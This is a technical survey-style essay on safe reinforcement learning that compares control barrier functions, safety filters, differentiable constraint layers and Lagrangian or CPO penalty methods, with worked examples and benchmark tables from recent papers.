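Even with known dynamics, finding a barrier function is hard for most machines. One can train a neural network $B(s)$ for the purpose, with a loss that turns each requirement on a barrier function into a penalty. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use, in essence,

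$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L=\;&w_1\,\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\big[\rho(m_1-B(s))\big]+w_2\,\mathbb E_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\rho(B(s)+m_2)\big]\\
&+w_3\,\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\Big[\rho\Big(-\nabla B^\top f-\max_{a}\nabla B^\top g\,a-\alpha B\Big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

where $\rho$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,\cdot)$, the $w$'s are weights and the $m$'s are small margins. The first two terms push $B$ above zero on sampled safe states and below zero on sampled unsafe ones. The last penalizes states in which even the best available action breaks the barrier condition. Training starts with the first two terms and phases in the last.

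For the cart, the plain distance $B=d$ would do well on the first two terms. But its rate of change doesn't contain the action, so the last term pushes the network towards a function that also depends on speed.

A low loss shows only that the conditions hold on most of the sampled states. A trained $B$ is therefore a soft constraint until someone proves that it satisfies the barrier condition everywhere.

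### Proving that the network is a valid barrier

The proof has to cover infinitely many states. Earlier tools gave the exact formulas to a general-purpose logic solver, which becomes very slow as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues replace every nonlinear part with straight-line bounds on a small region of states. For example, when $y$ is between 0 and 1, $\tanh(y)$ lies between $0.76y$ and $0.79y+0.07$. Linear bound propagation passes such bounds from layer to layer to get linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output.

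The barrier condition also contains the network's gradient, which is a product of one matrix per layer, so they extended the technique to products. If $x\ge x_0$ and $y\ge y_0$, then $(x-x_0)(y-y_0)\ge0$, so $xy$ is at least $x_0y+xy_0-x_0y_0$, which is linear in $x$ and $y$. They bound the dynamics with a first-order approximation plus a limit on its error.

The condition then reduces to a linear inequality on each region. The regions are simplices (triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents), and a linear function takes its smallest value on a simplex at a corner, so a program only has to check the corners. If the bounds prove the condition, the region needs no more checking. If they prove a violation, the network isn't a valid barrier, and the state that violates the condition can be added to the training data. If they are too loose to decide, the program splits the region in two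 at its longest edge and checks each half.

All six of their test systems passed. The table compares the time with that of dReal, a logic solver, where they could run it on the same network:

| Hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
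| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

These times come from an old consumer graphics card, so better hardware would shorten them. But the systems are small, and one of the larger ones, a cart that balances a pole, has only four state variables. The computation in the last row took 36 minutes with a modest network because it needed three million regions. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of state variables, as can the size of the grids used to compute invariant sets.

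Once verified, $B$ can replace a hand-made barrier function in the quadratic program. The proof still relies on known formulas for $f$ and $g$.

### A guarantee from sampled steps

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) replaces those formulas with recorded single steps and a Lipschitz constant $L$. If two nearby state-action pairs are a distance $d$ apart, the states they lead to are at most $Ld$ apart.

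They join the sampled states into a mesh of simplices and define a function $W$ that is linear on each one, with $W\le0$ marking the safe set. Such a function is equivalent to a neural network with a standard activation, but an optimizer can set its values at the corners directly and impose hard constraints on them. At each corner $s$ of simplex $i$, with recorded next state $s'$, they require

$$W(s')-\gamma_i\,W(s)+b\,L\,c_i<0$$

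Here $\gamma_i\ge0$ is a constant that the optimizer chooses for the simplex, $b$ limits how steep $W$ may be, and $c_i$ is the simplex's diameter. The last term on the left covers the states between the samples. The next state from any such state differs by at most $Lc_i$ from the prediction based on the corners, which changes $W$ by at most $bLc_i$. If the inequality holds at every corner, it therefore holds everywhere in the mesh with certainty, not just with high probability. Where the condition is hard to meet, denser sampling shrinks the extra term by reducing $c_i$.

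The extra term also excludes some safe sets, because it requires that the system can move strictly inwards from every point of the boundary. The cart's largest safe set fails this test. Under full braking, a cart with no room to spare stays exactly on the boundary, so the method would have to use a smaller set. The experiments involve only two state variables, and standard ways of building the mesh become difficult beyond six. The guarantee also depends on $L$. Strong and colleagues note that one can estimate $L$ from data, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the proof.

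### Safety critics as layers

A walking robot has too many state variables for these proofs, and a small stumble can become a fall half a second later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely the robot is to avoid failure over the next $H$ steps. States from simulated runs are labeled safe if no failure follows within $H$ steps. Extra loss terms penalize drops in the estimate during safe stretches and abrupt changes between similar states. Because falls become rare as the policy improves, they store unsafe states separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. They train five critics and use a pessimistic average of their estimates.

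The layer treats the score $h$ like a barrier function. After the next step, the score must be at least $h-0.5\,(h-0.5)$. For example, a score of 0.9 may fall as low as 0.7, while a score of 0.3 must rise to at least 0.4.

The score is a nonlinear function of the action, so the layer replaces it with its tangent at the proposed action $z$. If $q$ is the gradient of the next score with respect to the action and $e$ is the amount by which the predicted score for $z$ falls short of the requirement, the corrected action is

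$$a=z+\frac{\max(0,\,e)}{\lVert q\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\;q$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five critics' scores and $\lambda$ is a constant, set to 1,000. With $\sigma=0$, this is the same kind of correction as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. For a shortfall of 0.1 and $q=(0.3,\,0.4)$, it adds $(0.12,\,0.16)$ to the action.

The $\sigma$ term matters when the critic is nearly flat. With $q=(0.003,\,0.004)$, the formula without it would add $(12,\,16)$, which is much too far from $z$ for the tangent to be a useful approximation. A disagreement of 0.2 between the critics cuts this step to about 40% of that size. But the $\sigma$ term also makes the layer enforce the limit least strictly where the critics disagree most, whereas the Gaussian-process method tightens the limit when the model is uncertain. The pessimistic average partly compensates for the looser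 enforcement, but the constraint is no longer hard.

Ju and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the next score. The state critic scores only states, so the layer predicts the next state with a differentiable simulator and then scores that state. The state-action critic predicts the next score directly from the current state and the proposed action, much as $Q(s,a)$ predicts the return.

The researchers trained a state critic and a state-action critic on a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested them with random pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. The state-action critic did better under pushes and on unfamiliar terrain, where the simulator's predictions no longer matched what happened. In one run, the state critic's predicted score dropped to about 0.5 while the real score stayed close to 1, and the layer made unnecessary corrections. The state critic did better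 when the actions were often noisy, which the researchers attribute to the state-action critic taking the noisy action as a direct input.

The robot completed more episodes with the state-action critic than with plain PPO or with PPO and a neural barrier function, across pushes and noise on both kinds of terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while 50 steps made the layer too cautious and sometimes lowered the success rate.

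The critic is far from reliable, though it did better than SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, in a comparison by Ju and colleagues. On flat ground, it gave warning 30 steps before a failure on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. On uneven ground, it classified 17.6% of unsafe episodes as safe, judging by their last five steps, compared with 24.8% for SafeFall. The layer can do little in the misclassified episodes, because it changes an action only when the predicted score falls too far.

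## How does a constraint layer change what a policy learns?

A correction determines which action the machine carries out and also affects training. Training adjusts a policy according to how small changes in its output change the return. Under action aliasing, the old and new outputs can lead to the same action, so the return doesn't change and gives no direction for improvement. Action aliasing affects filters and layers differently.

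### Two ways to train with the same correction

In state $s$ the network outputs $z$, and the correction turns $z$ into an allowed action $a=P(z)$. With a safety filter, the learning algorithm records $z$ as the action, and its critic learns $Q_F(s,z)$, the return to expect after proposing $z$. With a constraint layer, the algorithm records $a$, and its critic learns $Q_L(s,a)$, the return to expect after carrying out $a$. For a policy $z=\mu_\theta(s)$ that outputs one definite action, the two gradients are

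$$\begin{aligned}
\text{filter:}\quad&\mathbb E_s\big[\nabla_z Q_F(s,z)\;\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\big]\\
\text{layer:}\quad&\mathbb E_s\Big[\nabla_a Q_L(s,a)\;\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\;\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The middle factor in the second line is the Jacobian of the correction, which training with a filter never computes.

One training scheme treats the constraint layer's correction as part of the policy, and the other treats it as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both schemes have the same optimal value function, so the best policy achieves the same return in every state under either one. Both go from state to raw output to corrected action to next state, so every policy in one scheme has a counterpart in the other with the same return. Any difference in results has to come from how well training finds the optimum.

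### Gradients that ignore the correction

Some methods train the policy as if the constraint layer did not correct its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyzes how this affects several kinds of learning algorithm.

In Q-learning there is no separate policy network, and the controller picks the action with the highest return according to the critic. Projecting that action gives the nearest allowed action, which may not be the best allowed one. Suppose the earlier limit $a_1+a_2\le2$ applies and the return is $-(a_1-2)^2-9(a_2-1)^2$, so errors in the second component count nine times as much. The best action without the limit is $(2,1)$. Its projection, $(1.5,\,0.5)$, has a return of −2.5, while the best allowed action, $(1.1,\,0.9)$, has a return of −0.9. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the critic directly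 over the allowed actions.

A policy network can avoid this loss because training can move its raw output until the projected action is the best one. To do this, the training gradient has to include the effect of the projection. Gros and colleagues derive the matrix that must multiply the critic's slope, and for linear limits it is the Jacobian of the projection. Backpropagating through an exact projection layer multiplies by this same Jacobian, so it gives the correct gradient. In the example, the Jacobian is the matrix of halves that implicit differentiation gave earlier.

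Leaving the matrix out of the gradient can make training change a weight in the wrong direction. At $(1.5,\,0.5)$ the return above has slope $(1,9)$. Suppose that increasing some weight by one unit raises $z_1$ by 1 and $z_2$ by 0.5. Without the matrix, the gradient for that weight is $1+4.5=5.5$, so training increases it. But the projected action moves by $(0.25,\,-0.25)$ per unit of weight, which lowers the return by 2.

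Kasaura and colleagues tested a related shortcut. The critic learns from corrected actions, but the policy update evaluates the critic at the policy's raw output, where the critic may have no data. On a simulated two-joint arm with a cap on the sum of squared torques, the shortcut scored −4.65, while ordinary training with a filter scored 17.81. On a simulated two-legged walker with two limits, the scores were 856 and 3,959. Some earlier papers had used the shortcut as their baseline, which may have made their specialized methods look better than they were.

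### Policies that output a distribution

A stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution, and correcting the draws causes a different problem. The usual policy gradient needs the derivative of the logarithm of the action's probability density, but the correction can give a single action positive probability, and the density is not finite there. For example, under the barrier limit described earlier with $\alpha=1$, a cart 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s may accelerate at no more than −2.5 m/s². If the policy draws from a normal distribution with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, about 7% of the draws exceed the limit, and the correction changes all of them to exactly −2.5.

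Gros and colleagues show that one can use the density of the raw draw $z$ instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid s)\;A(s,a)\big]$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the corrected action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation that stays just inside the boundary. It multiplies the density by a factor that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the factor drops out of the derivative. The formula still holds as the approximation approaches the true projection. The formula doesn't contain the Jacobian, so training a stochastic policy this way doesn't require differentiating the correction.

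Some algorithms of this type, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), estimate the advantage with a critic that takes only the state as input. For these, the filter and the layer are equivalent because both put the same sampled actions, corrections and rewards into the same formula. Markgraf and colleagues prove that if both start from the same weights, every update is identical. The two had identical returns in their A2C experiments, so the filter is the obvious choice for A2C. The analysis excludes PPO because PPO modifies the gradient.

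### The flat critic and the singular Jacobian

Algorithms for deterministic policies need a critic that takes the action as an input, and with these algorithms action aliasing affects the two schemes differently. Suppose that under the same limit the best action is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which is inside the feasible set, and that the return is the negative squared distance from it. The network outputs $(3,3)$, the correction changes this to $(1,1)$, and the return is −0.5.

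A filter maps the outputs $(3,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1.5,\,1.5)$ to the same action, $(1,1)$, so they all give the same return. A perfect critic is therefore flat along the line segment joining them, and its slope at $(3,3)$ is zero. Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic.

With a constraint layer, the critic evaluates only allowed actions. Its gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(-1,-1)$, which points straight towards the best action. But the Jacobian of the projection maps this direction to zero, as in the earlier calculation, so the policy receives no gradient and does not change.

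More of the gradient is lost at a corner of the feasible set. Where two limits meet and the action has only two components, the layer maps a wedge of outputs to the same action, so its Jacobian there is zero. The Jacobian is also zero at any limit when the action is a single number, as it is for the braking cart. Whenever the layer corrects the cart's acceleration, that sample contributes nothing to the gradient.

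The layer's Jacobian always loses the perpendicular direction, but the critic is flat outside the feasible set only if it is accurate. A trained critic is a smooth function fitted to limited data, and its errors can leave a useful slope there. This would explain why filters often train more reliably than layers.

### Restoring the missing gradient

When a filter changes the policy's output $z$ to a different action $a$, designers commonly subtract $w\lVert z-a\rVert^2$ from the reward, where $w$ is a weight they choose. The critic's estimated return then falls as $z$ moves farther outside the feasible set, instead of staying flat.

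The same penalty doesn't solve this problem for a layer, because the critic takes the corrected action as its input and its gradient still has to pass through the layer's singular Jacobian. Instead, designers add the squared distance between the network's output and the corrected action directly to the policy's training loss. This distance loss pulls the output $(3,3)$ straight towards $(1,1)$. The pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance, so it brings the output to the boundary but not across it. The loss also depends only on the current step. Suppose the cart is 30 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The barrier limit allows this, so the distance loss is zero, even though the layer will have to start correcting within half a second.

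Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second critic that estimates the sum of all future penalties as a function of the raw output:

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(s,z)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,w\,\lVert z_t-a_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

The policy's update subtracts the gradient of the penalty critic's estimate, and this gradient reaches the weights without passing through the layer. For the cart at 30 metres, the estimate would include the upcoming corrections. The gradient can therefore push an output into the interior of the feasible set. Subtracting it also makes the layer's objective match that of a filter with a reward penalty.

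Kasaura and colleagues also tested Neural Frank–Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO), which avoids the Jacobian. It finds the allowed action that scores highest according to the critic's slope, moves the projected action a small step towards it, and trains the network to output the result. With the slope $(1,9)$ at $(1.5,\,0.5)$, and each component between 0 and 2, the highest-scoring allowed action is $(0,2)$. A step of 5% gives $(1.425,\,0.575)$ as the network's new target. The method did well on the two-joint arm, but on a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) it scored 6,213, compared with 8,255 for a plain filter. It also becomes much slower as the training batches grow.

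### What the benchmarks found

The benchmark of Kasaura and colleagues (2023) compared 13 algorithms with 10 random seeds each, on four simulated robots with limits on joint torques and power. Nine were variants of TD3, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies. The other four were variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a stochastic policy and rewards it for keeping its actions varied. The optimization layers, which used cvxpylayers, were too slow for the usual batch sizes of 100 or more, so the researchers ran an additional comparison with batches of 16:

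| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, filter | 5,826 | 3,193 | 3,409 |
| TD3, filter with penalty | 6,787 | 3,247 | 3,767 |
| TD3, optimization layer | 7,053 | 3,154 | 2,837 |
| TD3, optimization layer with penalty | 7,306 | 3,290 | 3,292 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 7,387 | 3,221 | 4,013 |
| SAC, filter | 8,059 | 3,303 | 3,483 |

The optimization layer clearly outperformed the plain filter on HalfCheetah but did worse on Walker2d, and the methods differed little on Hopper. Radial squashing, which always leaves some gradient, did at least as well as the optimization layer on all three tasks and took much less time. The small batches also hurt the filter's performance. With its usual batch size, the TD3 filter scored 8,255 on HalfCheetah, more than the optimization layer scored with the batch size it was limited to.

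The table has no row for SAC with the optimization layer because SAC's objective depends on the density of the final action, and that density doesn't exist when projection puts nonzero probability on the boundary of the feasible set. With a filter, SAC uses the density of the policy's raw output instead, which avoids the problem.

Markgraf and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with limits that keep the state safe. Their tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a household battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times. The table shows mean returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better:

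| Task | Filter | Layer | Filter, reward penalty | Layer, distance loss | Layer, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the layer did worse than the filter in three of the four tasks, partly because several of its training runs never converged. Adding a remedy greatly improved its performance in all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of the two improved layers always matched or beat the filter with a reward penalty.

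The results in the last three columns are biased somewhat upward, because they show the best of four penalty weights for each method, while the plain versions had only one try. Returns also vary a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 20 in the navigation task. The general pattern still seems credible because it agrees with the theory, but I wouldn't conclude much from a gap of one or two points.

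Which remedy worked better depended on where the best action lies. The distance loss did better in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The best allowed action is therefore usually on the boundary of the allowed set, and the distance loss moves the output there. The penalty critic did better in the other three tasks, which Markgraf and colleagues attribute to its ability to reach actions in the interior of the allowed set.

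Penalties can also make a policy too cautious. In the energy task, a reward penalty with $w=1$ reduced the filter's corrections from about 17 per episode to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. With A2C in the navigation task, every remedy lowered the return, in the worst case from −19.5 to −56.1. However, a policy trained without a penalty may come to depend on the filter's corrections. In the quadrotor task, the plain filter intervened about 194 times per episode, and the strongest reward penalty cut this to 46.

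Training with a layer took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long as training with a filter. The gap was smallest in the navigation task, because the program computes the set of safe actions directly. In the other tasks, each projection has to check that all possible next states stay in a safe set, which is a larger problem. The researchers measured these times with cvxpylayers and expect newer layers such as Πnet to narrow the gap. For now, they regard the plain filter as a strong baseline, particularly where a penalty weight would be hard to tune.

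### Training with a differentiable simulator

The methods above learn from sampled returns what an action is worth. A differentiable simulator is a physics simulator that software can backpropagate through, so it can compute the effect of an action on the reward directly. Walter and colleagues (2025) combined such simulators with corrections that keep the system safe. For a single step, the gradient of the reward with respect to the raw output is

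$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z}=\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\Big)\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The Jacobian of the correction is the last factor, and it stays there whether the designer counts the correction as part of the policy or of the simulator. The choice between filter and layer therefore makes little difference here. An inaccurate critic can't fill in the missing direction of the one-step gradient either, because the simulator computes that gradient without one.

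Gradients backpropagated through many simulation steps can vanish or explode. Walter and colleagues used short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which backpropagates through a short stretch of simulation and uses a critic to estimate the return after that. They compared projection with a ray map that shrinks all possible actions towards the centre of the feasible set until they fit inside it. The ray map also changes actions that were already feasible, but its Jacobian never reduces the gradient to zero in any direction. If the feasible set is a ball of radius 1 inside a ball of possible actions of radius 4, the gradient along the ray shrinks to a quarter.

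They trained each version ten times on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system:

| Training with SHAC | Pendulum, stuck runs | Quadrotor, return | Energy, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 of 10 | −157 | −114,164 |
| Projection | 2 of 10 | −333 | −89,167 |
| Ray map | 0 of 10 | −251 | −8,793 |

The pendulum's action is a single torque, so projection removes the whole gradient whenever it intervenes, and two runs never recovered. The runs that converged balanced the pendulum as well as those without correction. On the quadrotor, both corrections slowed learning. On the energy system, where noise makes the simulator's gradients unreliable, they helped. Walter and colleagues suggest that smaller gradients may have stabilized training there, although PPO, which doesn't use the simulator's gradients, reached −2,293 with projection.

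With the distance loss added, projection performed as well as uncorrected training, though one pendulum run still got stuck. The most reliable version combined the distance loss with a hyperbolic ray map. This map is closely related to radial squashing and moves allowed actions less than the linear map does. All ten of its runs converged in every task, and it had the best result among the corrected versions on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues also tried replacing the ray map's Jacobian with the identity matrix, which passes the gradient through unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, where the best actions are mostly safe, but five of the thirty runs across the three tasks got stuck.

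In another comparison, a ray map that moved all actions smoothly did better than one that moved only the disallowed actions, contrary to the usual aim of correcting as little as possible. The smooth version scored −251 on the quadrotor and −8,793 on the energy system, while the other scored −432 and −79,594. Walter and colleagues conclude that smoothness appears to matter more for learning than rare intervention. But the two versions used different approximations of the centre, which may account for part of the difference.

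Walter and colleagues also trained SAC with the correction as part of the environment, the combination that did so well in the benchmark of Kasaura and colleagues. On the pendulum, its return fell from −14 without a correction to −1,083 with projection. They attribute the drop to a mismatch: SAC relies on the probability of the action it chose, but the system carries out the corrected action. The same mismatch did little harm in the earlier benchmark, so the amount of correction a task requires probably matters too. Neither study tested this directly.

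On the pendulum, SHAC took about five times as long with projection as without correction, and about ten times as long with the ray map. Much of the ray map's extra time goes into approximating the centre of the feasible set in every state.

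## How do constraint layers compare with penalties?

The usual alternative to a constraint layer is to penalize violations during training so that the policy learns to avoid them. As the robot arm described at the start showed, a fixed penalty is hard to set well. Later methods adjust the penalty during training or limit how much each update can change the policy.

### Prices, budgets and constrained updates

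All these methods use a cost signal $c_t\ge0$, which the environment returns along with the reward. It might be 1 for every step a robot spends in a hazardous zone and 0 otherwise. A fixed penalty replaces the reward $r_t$ with $r_t-\beta c_t$, which works with any learning algorithm.

With a Lagrangian method, the designer states a budget instead. The task becomes to maximize the expected return $J_r$ while keeping the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c$, at or below a budget $d$. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The algorithm trains the policy to maximize $J_r-\lambda\,(J_c-d)$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes:

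$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost measured in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost. With a budget of 25 and $\eta=0.01$, a measured cost of 45 raises the multiplier by 0.2, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

The penalty multiplier tends to oscillate under this rule. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit of 25, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then drifts down until violations return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and steadies the multiplier with a controller from control engineering. Another approach uses a network to compute a separate multiplier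 for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network's high multiplier for a hazard spreads to safe states nearby. Its remedy is a term that reacts to a violation immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, has no price to tune. It chooses each change of weights $\Delta$ by solving a small optimization problem:

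$$\max_\Delta\; g_r^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_c+g_c^\top\Delta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\delta$$

The vectors $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of return and cost with respect to the weights. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the average cost is 24 and the budget is 25, an update may raise the predicted cost by at most 1. If the cost is 40 and no permitted change brings it down to 25, CPO takes the step that reduces the cost most, regardless of the reward.

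Like an optimization layer, CPO solves a constrained problem, but it does so once per update instead of once per action, and it constrains an average. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), each update can in theory exceed the budget only by a small second-order error, but in practice the overshoot can last. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed near or above the limit during training, and the costs of two Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit throughout. That paper promotes a rival method, but the gap between theory and practice isn't surprising, since CPO estimates its gradients and costs from a limited number of episodes.

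### An average budget allows crashes

Suppose an episode of the braking cart lasts 1,000 steps, each step spent within a metre of the wall costs 1, and the budget is 25. One policy spends 20 steps in that last metre in every episode and never touches the wall. Another stays out of it in 95 episodes out of 100, but in the other five it hits the wall and stays there for 400 steps. Both have an average cost of 20, so both satisfy the constraint, and the learning algorithm does not favour the first. If the cost is instead 1 per crash, the budget limits the crash rate, but any positive budget still permits some crashes.

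Trained policies behave like this. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports six training runs of a Lagrangian method on a task where a simulated car must reach a goal, with 200 test episodes per run. About 79% of the episodes stayed within budget, but 13.2% of all episodes exceeded four times the budget, so most violations were large.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget suits costs such as wear or battery use, where a little is acceptable. They say that no collision is acceptable for a robot working next to people, so choosing a budget of 25 confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm.

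Some methods aim to constrain individual steps. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, bounds the highest cost of any step in an episode with high probability. This is closer to what a constraint layer provides, but the policy still has to learn to satisfy the bound.

### Why not set the budget to zero?

Because costs are never negative, a policy whose expected total cost is exactly zero almost surely never violates the constraint. A zero budget is therefore as strict as a limit at every step, but it is hard to get a learning algorithm to meet it.

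With $d=0$, the Lagrangian rule above can never lower the multiplier, because the measured cost is never below the budget. A bad start to training can leave the multiplier so high that the policy does nothing useful, while a low multiplier leaves the policy unsafe. Even a small positive budget can be too tight. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested a Lagrangian method with budgets of 25 and 2, and the stricter budget gave a lower reward and worse safety.

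CPO fails in a different way, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with an example, restated here with a robot that chooses whether to enter a room. Inside, one route is safe and leads to a reward, and another sometimes damages the robot. The best policy always enters and takes the safe route, at zero cost. But an untrained robot sometimes takes the risky route, so entering more often raises the expected cost, and CPO never lets the probability of entering increase. If the robot starts by entering 30% of the time, it can never collect more than 30% of the available reward.

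Wagner and colleagues change the update to require only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so that the policy can still learn the safe route. They prove that an idealized version reaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, if there are finitely many states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version uses approximate gradients and has weaker guarantees. They also assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no damage. A constraint layer doesn't need that assumption if its model is accurate.

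### Results on the same tasks

Most benchmarks of safe reinforcement learning compare penalties with other penalties. OpenAI's Safety Gym established this approach in 2019 with simulated robots that navigate around hazards, and Safety-Gymnasium extended it in 2023. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs such tasks on graphics processors and compares seven methods on eight tasks, with ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. The methods include a fixed penalty, Lagrangian methods and a simplified relative of CPO. No method was best across all the tasks, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved. A policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25, so it could still have a much higher cost in some episodes.

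A few studies include a constraint layer, usually the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. In *GUARD* (2023), this layer earned little reward and failed to learn safe policies in most tasks, while the Lagrangian method balanced reward and cost reasonably well in all of them.

The robot experiments of Chen and colleagues give a similar picture. The table adds a Lagrangian version of PPO to the methods compared earlier. Each cell shows the average return, followed by the average cost per step:

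| Task | Lagrangian PPO | Safety layer | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 991; 0.11 | 933; 0.087 | 1,104; 0.016 |
| Kuka-Reach | −289; 0.08 | −257; 0.24 | −138; 0.0032 |
| InMoov-Stretch | −283; 0.03 | −288; 0.08 | −134; 0.007 |

The learned layer did slightly better than the Lagrangian method on the speed-limit task and clearly worse on the other two. A layer with a poor model can allow constraint violations, as a penalty can, and won't necessarily prevent more of them.

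ACS combines the two approaches. It trains a policy with a Lagrangian multiplier, then adjusts each proposed action in a few gradient-based steps until a learned estimate of the risk is within a set tolerance. A tolerance of 1 turns the adjustment off. On Kuka-Reach, lowering the tolerance from 1 to 0.2 reduced the cost from 0.05 to 0.0032 and improved the return from −222 to −138. Lowering it to 0.05 hardly reduced the cost further and worsened the return to −196.

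Constraint layers can outperform penalties when the model is good. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) trained a simulated quadrotor, restricted to a vertical plane, to follow a path. One agent was penalized for violations, and the other had its actions projected onto ones verified as safe using a model. The projected agent converged in 400,000 training steps and stayed within the limits, while the penalized agent took 2 million steps and still broke them.

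### Training a quadrotor with a filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) contains the most detailed comparison. A simulated quadrotor must fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its position limits are 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly violates them. The drone earns the maximum reward of 1 per step when it is exactly on the path, so the maximum return is 250.

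The baselines trained without a filter, with a penalty of $\beta$ for each step in violation. The alternative made three changes:

- A predictive safety filter corrected every action during training.
- The reward included the correction penalty described in the previous section, here with weight $\alpha$.
- Episodes started only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan.

The researchers trained each version with five seeds and then tested it with the filter on and off:

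| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Return, filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
| Training steps in violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

The biggest difference is in violations during training. Even with the best penalty, the drone was outside its limits two-thirds of the time. The filter reduced this to 0.22%, which remained because the filter was deliberately allowed to exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other plan.

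The final returns differ much less. The best filtered version beat the best penalty by about 2%, while the standard deviation of each return is about 14 points, so it is hard to claim that training with the filter gives a better policy than training with a well-chosen penalty and adding the filter afterwards. Without any penalty, though, adding the filter afterwards lowered the return from 222 to 200. It also made the drone chatter, with its inputs swinging back and forth as the policy kept pushing against a limit and the filter kept stopping it. Penalizing either corrections or violations greatly reduced the chatter.

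With the filter and $\alpha=10$, the policy passed a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer training steps than the fastest baseline, but each step took about five times as long. Training with the filter therefore takes fewer flights but more computing time, which is worthwhile only if flights are expensive.

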